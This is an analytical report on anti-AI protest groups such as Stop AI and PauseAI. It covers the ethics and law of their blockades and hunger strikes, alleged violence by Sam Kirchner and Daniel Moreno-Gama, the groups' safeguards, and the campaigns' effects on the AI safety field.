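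The blockade is easier to defend on Brownlee's account than on Rawls's. Kaufmyn was sincere, took a personal risk and tried to explain herself, so Brownlee would probably say that she had a right to protest as she did and that the state should have been reluctant to jail her. Having that right would not make the blockade a good idea.

Delmas's duty to rescue seems to fit protesters who think everyone is about to die, but a rescue has to have some prospect of helping. A passer-by should break down a locked gate to reach a drowning child, but has no reason to break down a different gate to show how much drowning matters. Chaining shut an empty office looks more like the second case, unless the publicity helps.

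### Obstruct or obey?

Stop AI argues that people may obstruct OpenAI because it is about to cause a disaster. As Reichstadter locked the door, he said, "We have a right to protect our own lives", and claimed a right to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat. The group later described its blockades as an attempt to slow OpenAI down, which goes beyond making a point. Rawls saw civil disobedience as an appeal to fellow citizens' sense of justice, but obstruction can work without persuading anyone.

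The best-known theory behind this kind of protest comes from Gene Sharp, an American political scientist. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), Sharp argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of their people, who can bring them down by withdrawing it. He listed 198 methods, including obstruction, occupation and fasting. Some work by changing an opponent's mind, and others by leaving the opponent no choice. Reichstadter has long believed in this approach. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes how he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and told viewers that "civil resistance works".

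Sharp's theory fits a strike or a boycott better than it fits Stop AI. Striking workers withhold labor that their employer needs. OpenAI doesn't need anything from a handful of protesters outside its door, so they have no cooperation to withdraw and can only get in the way until the police arrive. Its engineers could do far more damage by refusing to work, as could its chip and electricity suppliers. If Sharp was right that power depends on cooperation, campaigners should spend their time persuading those people, and a blockade that irritates them could make this harder.

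PauseAI obeys the law partly to protect its reputation, which it needs to get meetings with politicians. It also wants governments to sign a treaty and enforce it against some of the world's richest companies. A group can break the law and still ask for stricter laws, as the suffragettes did, but opponents can then easily accuse it of hypocrisy. Lawful protest is also open to more people, including those who could lose a job or a visa over an arrest.

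Research on other movements mostly supports PauseAI's case for obeying the law. Disruptive tactics tend to make people dislike the protesters, and any benefit to moderate groups is uncertain. But this is an argument about results, so it would be weaker if lawful protest kept growing for years and governments still did nothing.

### Why the necessity defence rarely works

Necessity is an affirmative defence, which means the defendant usually admits the act but gives a reason why it shouldn't lead to a conviction. The standard example is a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. CALI's *Chapter Ten*, part of an open American criminal law textbook, covers necessity alongside self-defence and insanity.

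California's standard jury instruction on necessity has six elements. The defendant has to prove all six, but only as "more likely than not". Before the jury can consider the defence, the judge has to decide that there is enough evidence for it.

| What the defendant must prove | How it applies to blocking an AI company |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant harm to someone | In November 2025 Kaufmyn put the danger within "one to three years", which is soon for a catastrophe but slow for an emergency |
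| She had no adequate legal alternative | Police had offered the sidewalk, and she could lobby, sue or campaign |
| Her act didn't create a greater danger than the one it avoided | Easy to meet, since a sit-in is far less dangerous than extinction |
| She really believed the act was necessary | Easy to meet for someone willing to go to jail |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Expert witnesses can show that the fear is reasonable, but not that a chain would help |
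| She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency | Easy to meet for someone who doesn't build AI |

The timing is a problem because the necessity defence is meant for dangers that leave no time to ask anyone else for help. Campaigners answer that by the time a dangerous AI system is running, it may be too late to stop it, so the last chance to act could come long before the harm. This argument is serious and may well hold for superintelligence, but the same reasoning would extend necessity to almost any long-term danger, and a court would have no obvious way to decide which chance was the last.

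The fifth element is probably even harder to establish. Even if Russell convinced every juror that superintelligence could kill everyone, they would still have to find it reasonable to think that chaining the doors was necessary to prevent this. Breaking in gets the hiker out of the cold, but chaining OpenAI's door did not reduce the danger, and police removed the chain the same day.

This also means that Kaufmyn's conviction is weak evidence of what the jurors thought of AI, since a juror could have agreed with everything Russell said and still voted to convict. Stop AI had promised that "a jury of normal people" would be asked about extinction for the first time in history, and Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans".

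Courts are also reluctant to treat a legal activity as a harm that a defendant was entitled to prevent. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), a California appeal court refused to let an anti-abortion protester use the necessity defence for this reason, and training an AI model is legal too. The same year, in *United States v. Schoon*, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the defence for people who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador. It held that people who break one law to protest about something else always have a legal alternative, because they can try to persuade Congress. State courts in California don't have to follow that ruling, but its reasoning applies easily to a blockade.

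Protesters sometimes win in court. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists over a protest at Kingsnorth, a coal power station, where five of them had climbed the chimney and painted on it. In a related defence, they argued that they had damaged property to protect other property, and the climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. They had an advantage over Kaufmyn because the station was already emitting carbon dioxide when they tried to shut it down.

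English judges now give protesters less room to defend their actions in court. Just Stop Oil (2026) describes the case of two supporters who sprayed orange paint on a historic Oxford library in 2023. Before the trial, the judge ruled out two possible defences, including that the activists believed the owners would have consented, and suggested that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty. They received suspended sentences in September 2026. Kaufmyn was given a fuller hearing than they were but was sentenced to jail.

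### Do extreme stakes justify more?

The usual objections to the blockade can seem petty compared with the possible end of humanity. If a blockade had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, it would save eight lives on average, which would far outweigh an afternoon's inconvenience for OpenAI's security guards.

But a blockade could also make the catastrophe more likely, for example by turning the public against a law that would have prevented it. If it had a two-in-a-billion chance of doing that, it would cost 16 lives on average, for a net loss of eight. With *N* lives at stake, a probability *a* that the protest prevents their deaths and a probability *b* that it causes them, the average number of lives saved is

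*N*(*a* − *b*)

If *b* is greater than *a*, a larger *N* makes things worse. So high stakes can't show that a protest is justified when nobody knows whether it helps. High stakes make it more important to find out, which is a reason to take evidence about backlash more seriously.

Uncertainty about the danger is less of a problem for campaigners. People don't need to be sure a building is on fire before they pull the alarm, and a 10% chance of extinction would justify very strong laws and more disruption than an ordinary policy dispute does. But even that risk wouldn't justify disrupting something unconnected to the danger.

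When many people make this judgement separately, it becomes more likely that someone will get it wrong and act. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 groups each consider a drastic action that would in fact do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This is a small risk with sit-ins, because police can end one within hours and the group can choose differently next time, but one group's mistaken sabotage could do permanent harm.

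Many other movements believe that the stakes are just as high. Real Media's *Heathrow Pause Verdict* reports that Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, told an English jury that climate change was the greatest threat humanity had ever faced, at a trial over a plan to fly drones near Heathrow airport. Some opponents of abortion believe that clinics kill hundreds of thousands of children a year. Some supporters of AI believe it will cure diseases that kill millions, and on that view PauseAI's success would be a disaster. If sincerely believing that many lives are at stake were enough to justify obstruction, all of these people would be justified in using it, including against each other.

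Campaigners can judge a tactic by asking whether they would accept it from a movement they opposed. This is fairer than relying on their claim to be right, which their opponents would also make. Most people could tolerate opponents who occasionally sit in a doorway, explain themselves and go to jail for a week, but not ones who burn down offices or attack staff whenever they feel sure enough. This test therefore allows short, open blockades and rules out violence, whoever is right about AI.

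A limit of this kind is necessary because the argument from extreme stakes doesn't set one. Anyone who cares only about the average number of lives saved and convinces themselves that an attack would slow AI down will conclude that they should attack. Campaigners who talk about companies' "attempted murder of everyone", as Stop AI did in explaining its blockades, therefore need a separate reason to remain nonviolent and need to state it just as clearly.

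Campaigners have several good reasons to reject violence. Injuring people is wrong in itself, and a programmer who makes a tiny contribution to a possible future disaster is nothing like an attacker with a knife. The usual case for self-defence requires an immediate threat and a response that would stop it, but AI companies can replace staff and rebuild offices, so an attack would be unlikely to stop them. Violence also loses public support more reliably than any other tactic, and it can't be undone if the person who chose it was wrong. Even Delmas, who allows for some violence, asks people to choose the least harmful course that could work, and an attack on an AI company's employees would fail that test too.

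### Hunger strikes

Two hunger strikes took place outside AI companies in September 2025. In San Francisco, Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge the danger to humanity and call for an end to AI development. He stopped after 30 days, saying his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei never responded. Reichstadter had also held a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022, outside the office of Miami-Dade County's mayor.

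Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked only for a public statement from Demis Hassabis that the company would halt frontier development if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, told Dazed that Hassabis had said AI might kill everyone, and that Hassabis's actions should match his words.

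A hunger striker who sits on a public pavement breaks no law and stops nobody from going to work, so Rawls's conditions for justified law-breaking don't apply. Fasting is also hard to fake and lasts much longer than a march. It lets people who think the danger is urgent show how seriously they take it without burdening anyone else.

Some people object that a hunger strike is blackmail, because the striker threatens to die unless someone gives in. The strength of this objection depends on the demand. Asking a company to close or be responsible for a death would be unreasonable, and a company that gave in would encourage the next striker to ask for something worse. Asking an executive for a meeting or a conditional promise is much milder. If strikers stop when a doctor tells them to, they put less pressure on others and are safer to imitate.

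A hunger strike can also put people other than the striker at risk. Reichstadter has two teenage children, and a group that celebrates fasting could encourage someone ill or very young to try it. Organisers can reduce these risks, though not eliminate them, by providing medical supervision and refusing to let vulnerable people take part. But they can't reasonably forbid an adult to fast for a cause.

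Hunger strikes have put the most pressure on targets who were responsible for keeping the striker alive. British prisons force-fed suffragettes because they didn't want them to die in custody. Even then, a government can refuse to concede, as Margaret Thatcher's did in 1981 while ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death. Anthropic had no such responsibility for a man on hunger strike outside its office, and could wait.

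Trazzi came closer to getting what he wanted. In 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, whereas Trazzi's requested statement didn't include the condition about countries. There's no evidence that the hunger strike prompted this, but an executive could at least meet his demand just by making a statement, without giving up the lead to a competitor.

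## How did people around the campaigns come to be linked to violence, and what did the groups do?

Two men with different ties to the campaigns have been linked to violence. Sam Kirchner, who co-founded Stop AI, allegedly punched a colleague in November 2025 and then disappeared. Callers told police that he was threatening to kill OpenAI staff. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama of trying to kill Sam Altman in April 2026. He had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, but PauseAI and Stop AI both say he was never a member. Neither man has a known conviction for violence.

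### Sam Kirchner's last week at Stop AI

Most of this account comes from Kirchner's colleagues, and his own side is missing. On October 28, 2025, Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. At a planning meeting on Sunday, November 16, Kirchner quarrelled with the others over the wording for a demonstration and left. Hall said Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused.

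Wynd Kaufmyn, who didn't see the alleged assault, said she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. Hall showed a reporter his discharge form, which supports his account of needing treatment but can't establish who hit him.

According to Hall, Kirchner was apologetic on Monday but said he didn't think nonviolence was working. Hall remembered him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Hall and Kaufmyn said that members called the San Francisco police that day and that nothing came of it. For the next few days, Stop AI dealt with the matter privately. It later said that Kirchner had agreed to publicly admit what he had done, and that members were in contact with him as late as Thursday evening.

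Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, November 21, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He was due at a press conference on the courthouse steps at 8 a.m., and he missed that day's hearing over the OpenAI blockades. Members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty, with his laptop and phone still there. They contacted the police again and, this time, the AI companies.

WIRED reported that police received a 911 call just before 11 a.m. about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. A recording of police radio included a claim that he may have bought weapons. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside, circulated three photographs of the suspect, and advised anyone leaving to remove their badge and avoid clothing with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

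The police account is more alarming than Stop AI's. Callers said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. When Stop AI named him on Saturday, it said it knew of no specific threat and hadn't believed he had a weapon. The difference is odd because some of the callers seem to have been his own colleagues, and it can't be explained without the calls. One caller may have heard a threat that the statement's writers hadn't, or a caller's fear that he might buy a weapon may have turned into a report that he had.

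The court record covers very little of this. KQED reported that the warrant for Kirchner's arrest concerns only the missed hearing and doesn't accuse him of assaulting Hall or threatening anyone.

In early December police were still searching for Kirchner and warned that he could be armed and dangerous. Two people who knew him suspected he had gone camping, because he had taken his bicycle. Remmelt Ellen, another Stop AI activist, wrote, "I hope he's alive." Goldman (2026) described him as still missing in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, a Fortune article from April 15. There is no later report that anyone has found him, and none that he harmed anyone at an AI company.

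### Daniel Moreno-Gama and the attack on Altman's home

The court record is much fuller in this case. Three days after the attack, FBI special agent Villalobos set out the main allegations in a sworn affidavit (*Criminal Complaint*, 2026). Such an affidavit only has to show probable cause for an arrest, and Villalobos states that this one omits some of what investigators knew.

Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6, according to records described in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). He spent the night of April 8 in Redding, in far northern California, for reasons the authorities haven't explained, and returned the next day.

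The affidavit alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10 he threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and say they recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

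The document had three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", the writer said he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman and listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He also wrote that anyone urging others to kill "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

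*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, described the document as admitting the attempt. But the writer evidently didn't know whether Altman would live, so it reads more like a statement of intent. If Moreno-Gama wrote it, it is strong evidence that he planned the attack.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The firearm charge refers to the incendiary device, which federal law counts as a firearm, and not to the gun that a housekeeper reportedly found two days later in a hotel room registered to him.

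California prosecutors brought eight more charges against Moreno-Gama, including two of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). Authorities said he had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). On May 5 he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026).

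His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been in "an acute mental health crisis", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that there was no evidence of mental health issues and that the defendant had understood "what he believed his mission to be".

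The defence has since gained some support. At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his lawyers, who had been seeking diversion in June, were not pursuing it for the time being. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now in treatment. The diagnosis makes it hard to argue that there is no evidence of illness, but a person can be psychotic and still intend to kill, so a court will have to decide what he intended.

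The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. The press doesn't appear to have reported its outcome, or a verdict in the state or federal case. In June, police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him. They thought she might have helped him, though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

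Moreno-Gama had little known contact with the campaigns. PauseAI told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had joined its server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none containing "explicit calls to violence". On December 3, 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said the server was separate from her organisation's channels and that he "didn't get any further in onboarding".

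He also introduced himself on Stop AI's forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI said that someone answered with a firm yes and that he stopped posting after that, several months before the attack. Both groups condemned the attack. They had an obvious interest in downplaying his involvement, but the FBI affidavit doesn't mention either group.

### What the groups' safeguards could have caught

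The groups had rules against violence well before either case. The table compares the main safeguards with what is known about each man.

| Safeguard | Kirchner | Moreno-Gama |
|---|---|---|
| Signed promise of nonviolence | He often professed nonviolence, so he would probably have signed | He apparently never got far enough to sign one |
| Checks on protest signs | Could catch violent wording, but not a change of mind | There is no report that he came to a protest |
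| Forum moderation | The clearest warnings came in person | He left two ambiguous messages on two groups' forums |
| Control of funds | Hall refused him money | He had no access to any |
| Expulsion | Ended his role, but couldn't control what he did next | There was no membership to end |
| Warning others | Members told police, then the companies | Nobody is known to have had clear grounds |

PauseAI US has the strictest rules. Its volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. At protests, organisers turn away signs with violent words or images, including blood, and a volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the sidewalk. Kirchner, then operating as "No AGI", helped with one of its protests outside OpenAI on February 12, 2024. PauseAI US says the event followed its usual standards.

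These rules gave PauseAI US a reason to expel Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter ("I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman), but did not restrain the two men once they had their own group.

Stop AI was less consistent. It said it banned even jokes about violence, and it apparently enforced this when Moreno-Gama asked. Yet in September 2024, according to Techdirt, Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He wasn't telling anyone to shoot, and nobody has accused him of violence, but a newcomer who read the post could reasonably have wondered how seriously the group took its rule. Stop AI says it removed both founders, including Reichstadter, in 2025, though there is no sign that this post was the reason for his removal.

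Campaigners probably had their best chance to notice Moreno-Gama when he put his question to Stop AI, but even that was a poor chance, because he might have wanted to discuss political theory or to know whether the forum would protect him from violent posters. A moderator could have answered yes and then asked him privately why he wanted to know. Banning violent talk keeps a forum decent, but people also learn to keep quiet about what they are thinking, so a moderator who only enforces the ban may miss a warning.

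Reporting every worrying message to the police wouldn't work either. Suppose a server has 10,000 members, one of whom is dangerous, and moderators spot a dangerous member 90% of the time and wrongly flag 1% of the others. They would flag about 100 harmless people and, probably, the dangerous one. These numbers are invented, and real moderators would probably be much less accurate. When about 99% of flags are wrong, it is sensible to talk quietly with a flagged member instead of calling the FBI.

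Kirchner's colleagues had much more information because they knew him. Techdirt cites a report that Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, and that several of them had once shared a house. Friends had already noticed that he was under strain, and one had talked to him about toning it down. An adviser to the group later wrote about feeling responsible for not seeing that he might go so far.

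Refusing Kirchner money may have been the most useful thing anyone did that week. Hall said that, given Kirchner's demeanour, he was worried about what Kirchner might spend it on. But because Hall could grant or refuse access to the money, he had to face Kirchner alone. If the group had required two people to approve any payment, Kirchner would have had less to gain by cornering one of them. Requiring two approvals is an ordinary precaution against theft that a group of 20 people can manage.

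Expulsion is harder to judge. Stop AI's leader, Hall, accused Kirchner of punching him and had a right to be safe from him, so the group could hardly keep Kirchner as a member. But a group that expels someone also loses track of him, and may take away the friends and routine that were keeping him stable. The US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center warned schools in 2018 that removing a student doesn't eliminate the risk, since some attackers are former students. Stop AI seems to have understood this, because members kept talking to Kirchner after the alleged assault, but he still disappeared.

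### Should Stop AI have warned people sooner?

Stop AI told the police about Kirchner within a day of the alleged assault, but took about five days to tell the AI companies and six to tell the public. Its critics have generally been kind about this response. City Journal, a conservative magazine, wrote that the group's ideology had helped create nearly ideal conditions for "a righteous assassin", but credited it with publicising his disappearance and alerting the police.

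Members had reasons to wait. Kirchner had apologised and was still answering them, and they didn't think he had a weapon. Publicly naming him as a possible killer could have ruined his life over something he said after a fight, and might have pushed him towards the act they feared. Since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, therapists in California have had a legal duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens, but friends and fellow activists generally have no such duty.

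Those reasons count against a public warning on Monday, but much less against a private one to OpenAI. Hall feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees, and the group took this seriously enough to call the police. OpenAI's guards already knew Kirchner from the blockades, so a phone call would have let them watch for him without naming him publicly. If he had calmed down, the call would have done little harm. The case for calling became even stronger once the police had apparently done nothing.

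Police could also have done more, if Hall and Kaufmyn's account of Monday's call is right. California allows officers to ask a judge for a gun violence restraining order, which temporarily bars someone from having or buying guns. There is no report that anyone sought one. But the police account of that first call is missing, and an officer might have had little to act on if the caller sounded only mildly worried.

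Stop AI also had an interest in keeping the matter quiet. Kirchner was a defendant in a trial that the group hoped would publicise the danger from AI, and a press conference was planned for that Friday. There is no evidence that this delayed the warning, but people who have spent months preparing for such an event are badly placed to decide alone whether one of its main speakers is dangerous. Someone outside the group, such as a lawyer or a professional threat assessor, could have made that judgement with less at stake.

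The wording of the eventual warning annoyed some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum. Stop AI told Kirchner that he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from" and finished, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader found the slogan badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being attacked, which seems right. Telling Kirchner he could still come back is easier to defend, despite the alleged assault, because people are more dangerous when they think they have nothing left to lose.

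### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks both cases were foreseeable. On this view, a person who believes that everyone will soon die can excuse nearly anything that might prevent it. Friends who keep raising the moral stakes make this more likely, and someone young, anxious and looking for a purpose may eventually act. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore is "never advocating violence" but accuses her of "raising the stakes about doom". Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that vulnerable people can become radicalised without any explicit call to violence.

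Some evidence supports Weiss-Blatt's view. In December 2024, almost a year before Kirchner disappeared, she asked publicly whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to the American who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Kirchner had said on a podcast that criminal records didn't matter if everyone was going to be dead soon, and he often talked about AI killing his sister. One part of the document that police say they took from Moreno-Gama was devoted to extinction.

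But both men had other troubles. Kirchner was about to stand trial and had just lost an argument inside the group he founded, which had chosen another leader weeks earlier. Hall thought the change in message had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he was psychotic. Fear of extinction may have only given each man's distress a target, or it may have caused the distress too. Even Moreno-Gama's document, if he wrote it, only shows how he explained himself.

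Some violence connected with AI has no obvious link to fears of extinction. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that presents the shooting as an example of people trying to stop an AI apocalypse by any means, but the note suggests a more local grievance.

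Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He compared the groups to the Luddites, English textile workers who he said turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. If being ignored drives people to violence, treating peaceful campaigners as extremists could make violence more likely.

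Campaigners go further and say that they prevent violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, said the attack on Altman's home made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but neither Kirchner's case nor Moreno-Gama's supports it. Kirchner had spent more than a year organising nonviolent protests and, by Hall's account, was exasperated by the movement's slow progress. Moreno-Gama had been on PauseAI's server for two years. But anyone who turned away from violence because of a march or a volunteer meeting would never appear in the news, so looking only at failures may make the campaigns seem less useful than they are.

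Silence about extinction isn't a realistic remedy either, because a frightened student can hear the idea without PauseAI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%, and several company executives have given similar warnings. If the danger is real, people also need to know about it to prevent it, just as epidemiologists would be expected to warn about a pandemic even if someone might attack a laboratory in response.

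But campaigners can choose how they describe the danger. "There is a serious chance that this technology kills us, and a treaty could stop it" describes a threat and a way to prevent it. Reichstadter's claim about OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead", turns the same fear into an accusation of murderous intent, which is almost certainly false, and directs it at people whose office the listener can find. PauseAI's policy of criticising actions and not people looks wiser after April 2026. Hall came to a similar view after Kirchner left, and said Stop AI would try to offer people hope as well as scaring them.

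### What two cases can show

We can learn almost nothing from two cases about how much extinction talk raises the risk of violence. As an invented example, suppose a million people have absorbed the message, and one of them would be expected to turn violent over AI without it. The chance of seeing exactly two cases is about 18% if the message has no effect and about 27% if it doubles the risk. Seeing two cases should therefore raise the odds of a doubling, relative to no effect, by only about half. The real evidence is weaker, because Kirchner is not known to have attacked an AI company.

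Research on larger numbers of people is more useful. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that radical opinions and radical actions need separate explanations, because the great majority of people with extreme views never do anything violent, and some people who turn violent had no extreme views beforehand. Their argument undermines the simplest version of Weiss-Blatt's claim, that belief leads to violence. It is compatible with a narrower version, in which a belief is harmless to nearly everyone but dangerous to a few people who are already in trouble.

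Threat assessment, the study of how to recognise people who are moving towards an attack, focuses more on behaviour than belief. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans, or approached them with a weapon, between 1949 and 1996. Fewer than one in ten had directly threatened the target or told the police beforehand. Many had serious mental health problems but could still plan. The findings suggest that a worrying person should not be dismissed because they are ill or have made no explicit threat. They also suggest that the district attorney and the defence may each be partly right about Moreno-Gama.

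A later typology of warning behaviours by the psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues includes a first act of violence unrelated to the eventual target, language suggesting that no alternative is left, and telling a third party about an intention to do harm. If Hall's account is accurate, Kirchner showed at least the first two within a day. Moreno-Gama's "It's time to actually act" could just about count as language suggesting no alternative, but campaigners often write sentences like that, usually about petitions. Researchers drew up these lists by looking back at known attackers, so the signs look much clearer in hindsight than they would to a moderator reading hundreds of messages.

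Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that about 64% had told family or friends that they intended to carry out terrorist activity. Protest groups are a likely place for people to say such things, and a member who hears one may not want to betray a friend to the police. A group can make reporting easier by naming someone in advance whom members can tell, and by agreeing who will then call the police and who will call the people at risk.

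## How have the campaigns affected the AI safety field?

The campaigns have divided the AI safety field over how to treat people who work at AI companies. There is little sign that the field has lost public support, recruits, money or access to politicians because of them, even after the allegations against Sam Kirchner in November 2025 and Daniel Moreno-Gama in April 2026. But few people have tried to measure these effects, and much of the evidence is anecdotal.

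### Shared friends, donors and conferences

For most of its history, the AI safety field worked through private conversations among researchers, executives and officials. According to Transformer, this was because people in the field feared public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to worry, because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the danger, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Most academics also considered the subject fringe until recently. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". With few allies in universities or politics, the field had good reason to value people who would listen, many of whom worked at AI companies.

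The campaigners came from the same circles as AI safety researchers. Holly Elmore was an effective altruist, and Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is an AI safety researcher studying for a doctorate at Oxford. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's biggest donors, both invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz is also the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Transformer, which reports on these groups, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that its publisher gets money from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

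These ties let a worried researcher phone a friend at OpenAI about a dangerous test result, but they also make it awkward to say in public that the friend's employer should stop. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews held that year with 17 experts, who were asked what the field had got wrong. Common answers were that it was insular and that its support for the leading companies had fed a race between them. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect a mistake. Another common answer was that the field had campaigned for an unhelpful pause, so experts who were uncomfortable with the companies didn't necessarily sympathise with the campaigners.

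### The open break

Stop AI has had the loudest conflicts with the field. In February 2025, one of its protesters jumped on stage at Effective Altruism Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference, during a talk by Neil Buddy Shah. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and chairs the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The protester called Shah a murderer and insulted the audience. In April, a protester started shouting at an event with Yoshua Bengio, an incident that Transformer also lists among Stop AI's attacks on the field.

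Shah at least had a formal role at an AI company, but Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had signed the 2023 pause letter and is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction. Stop AI has also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings long predate the group. Stop AI had less to lose in the field than PauseAI, since one of its most prominent supporters, the writer Émile Torres, is a fierce critic of both AI safety and effective altruism. Nobody seems to have asked either audience whether the interruption changed any minds.

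ControlAI's dispute with the field is about money and candour. Its explanation of its lobbying plan devotes more than 500 words to criticising Open Philanthropy. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, broadened the criticism in February 2026 in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. Alfour wrote that someone worried about extinction could always find a respectable alternative to telling politicians about it, such as investing in Anthropic, joining a company's safety team, testing models or working at a think tank that hardly mentions the subject. Alfour considered each choice defensible on its own, but saw a pattern of people trying not to alienate friends with ties to AI companies.

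Readers objected that Alfour was accusing people of avoidance without showing that ControlAI's method worked better. One reader counted 35 members of the House of Commons among ControlAI's 112 supporters at the time, looked up five at random and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. That MP's speech relied on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models. Alfour had belittled this kind of technical work.

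Alfour's complaint about candour has better support. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes a joint submission that about ten organisations wrote to an international consultation. Most of them had signed an earlier call for "red lines" on AI, but the final text named no specific risk because the organisations feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign. Its head has an interest in promoting advocacy, but the account is more credible because it includes an unflattering admission that CeSIA deleted the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional.

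Elmore's break with the field was more personal. In her farewell to the Effective Altruism Forum, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she said she would no longer attend parties where she had to be nice to people who worked for AI companies. She wrote that they could not be her friends, but could contact her to "spill dirt" or get help leaving. She told readers they should be ashamed of their complicity.

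One of Elmore's targets was Joe Carlsmith, who announced in 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. Carlsmith had written that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". Elmore called him a "sellout". An interviewer who had sympathised with Carlsmith wrote in *The moral critic of the AI industry* that her response made the interviewer wonder whether that sympathy was too forgiving. This is one of the few recorded cases of public shaming making an onlooker reconsider, although the interviewer only questioned an attitude and did not change careers.

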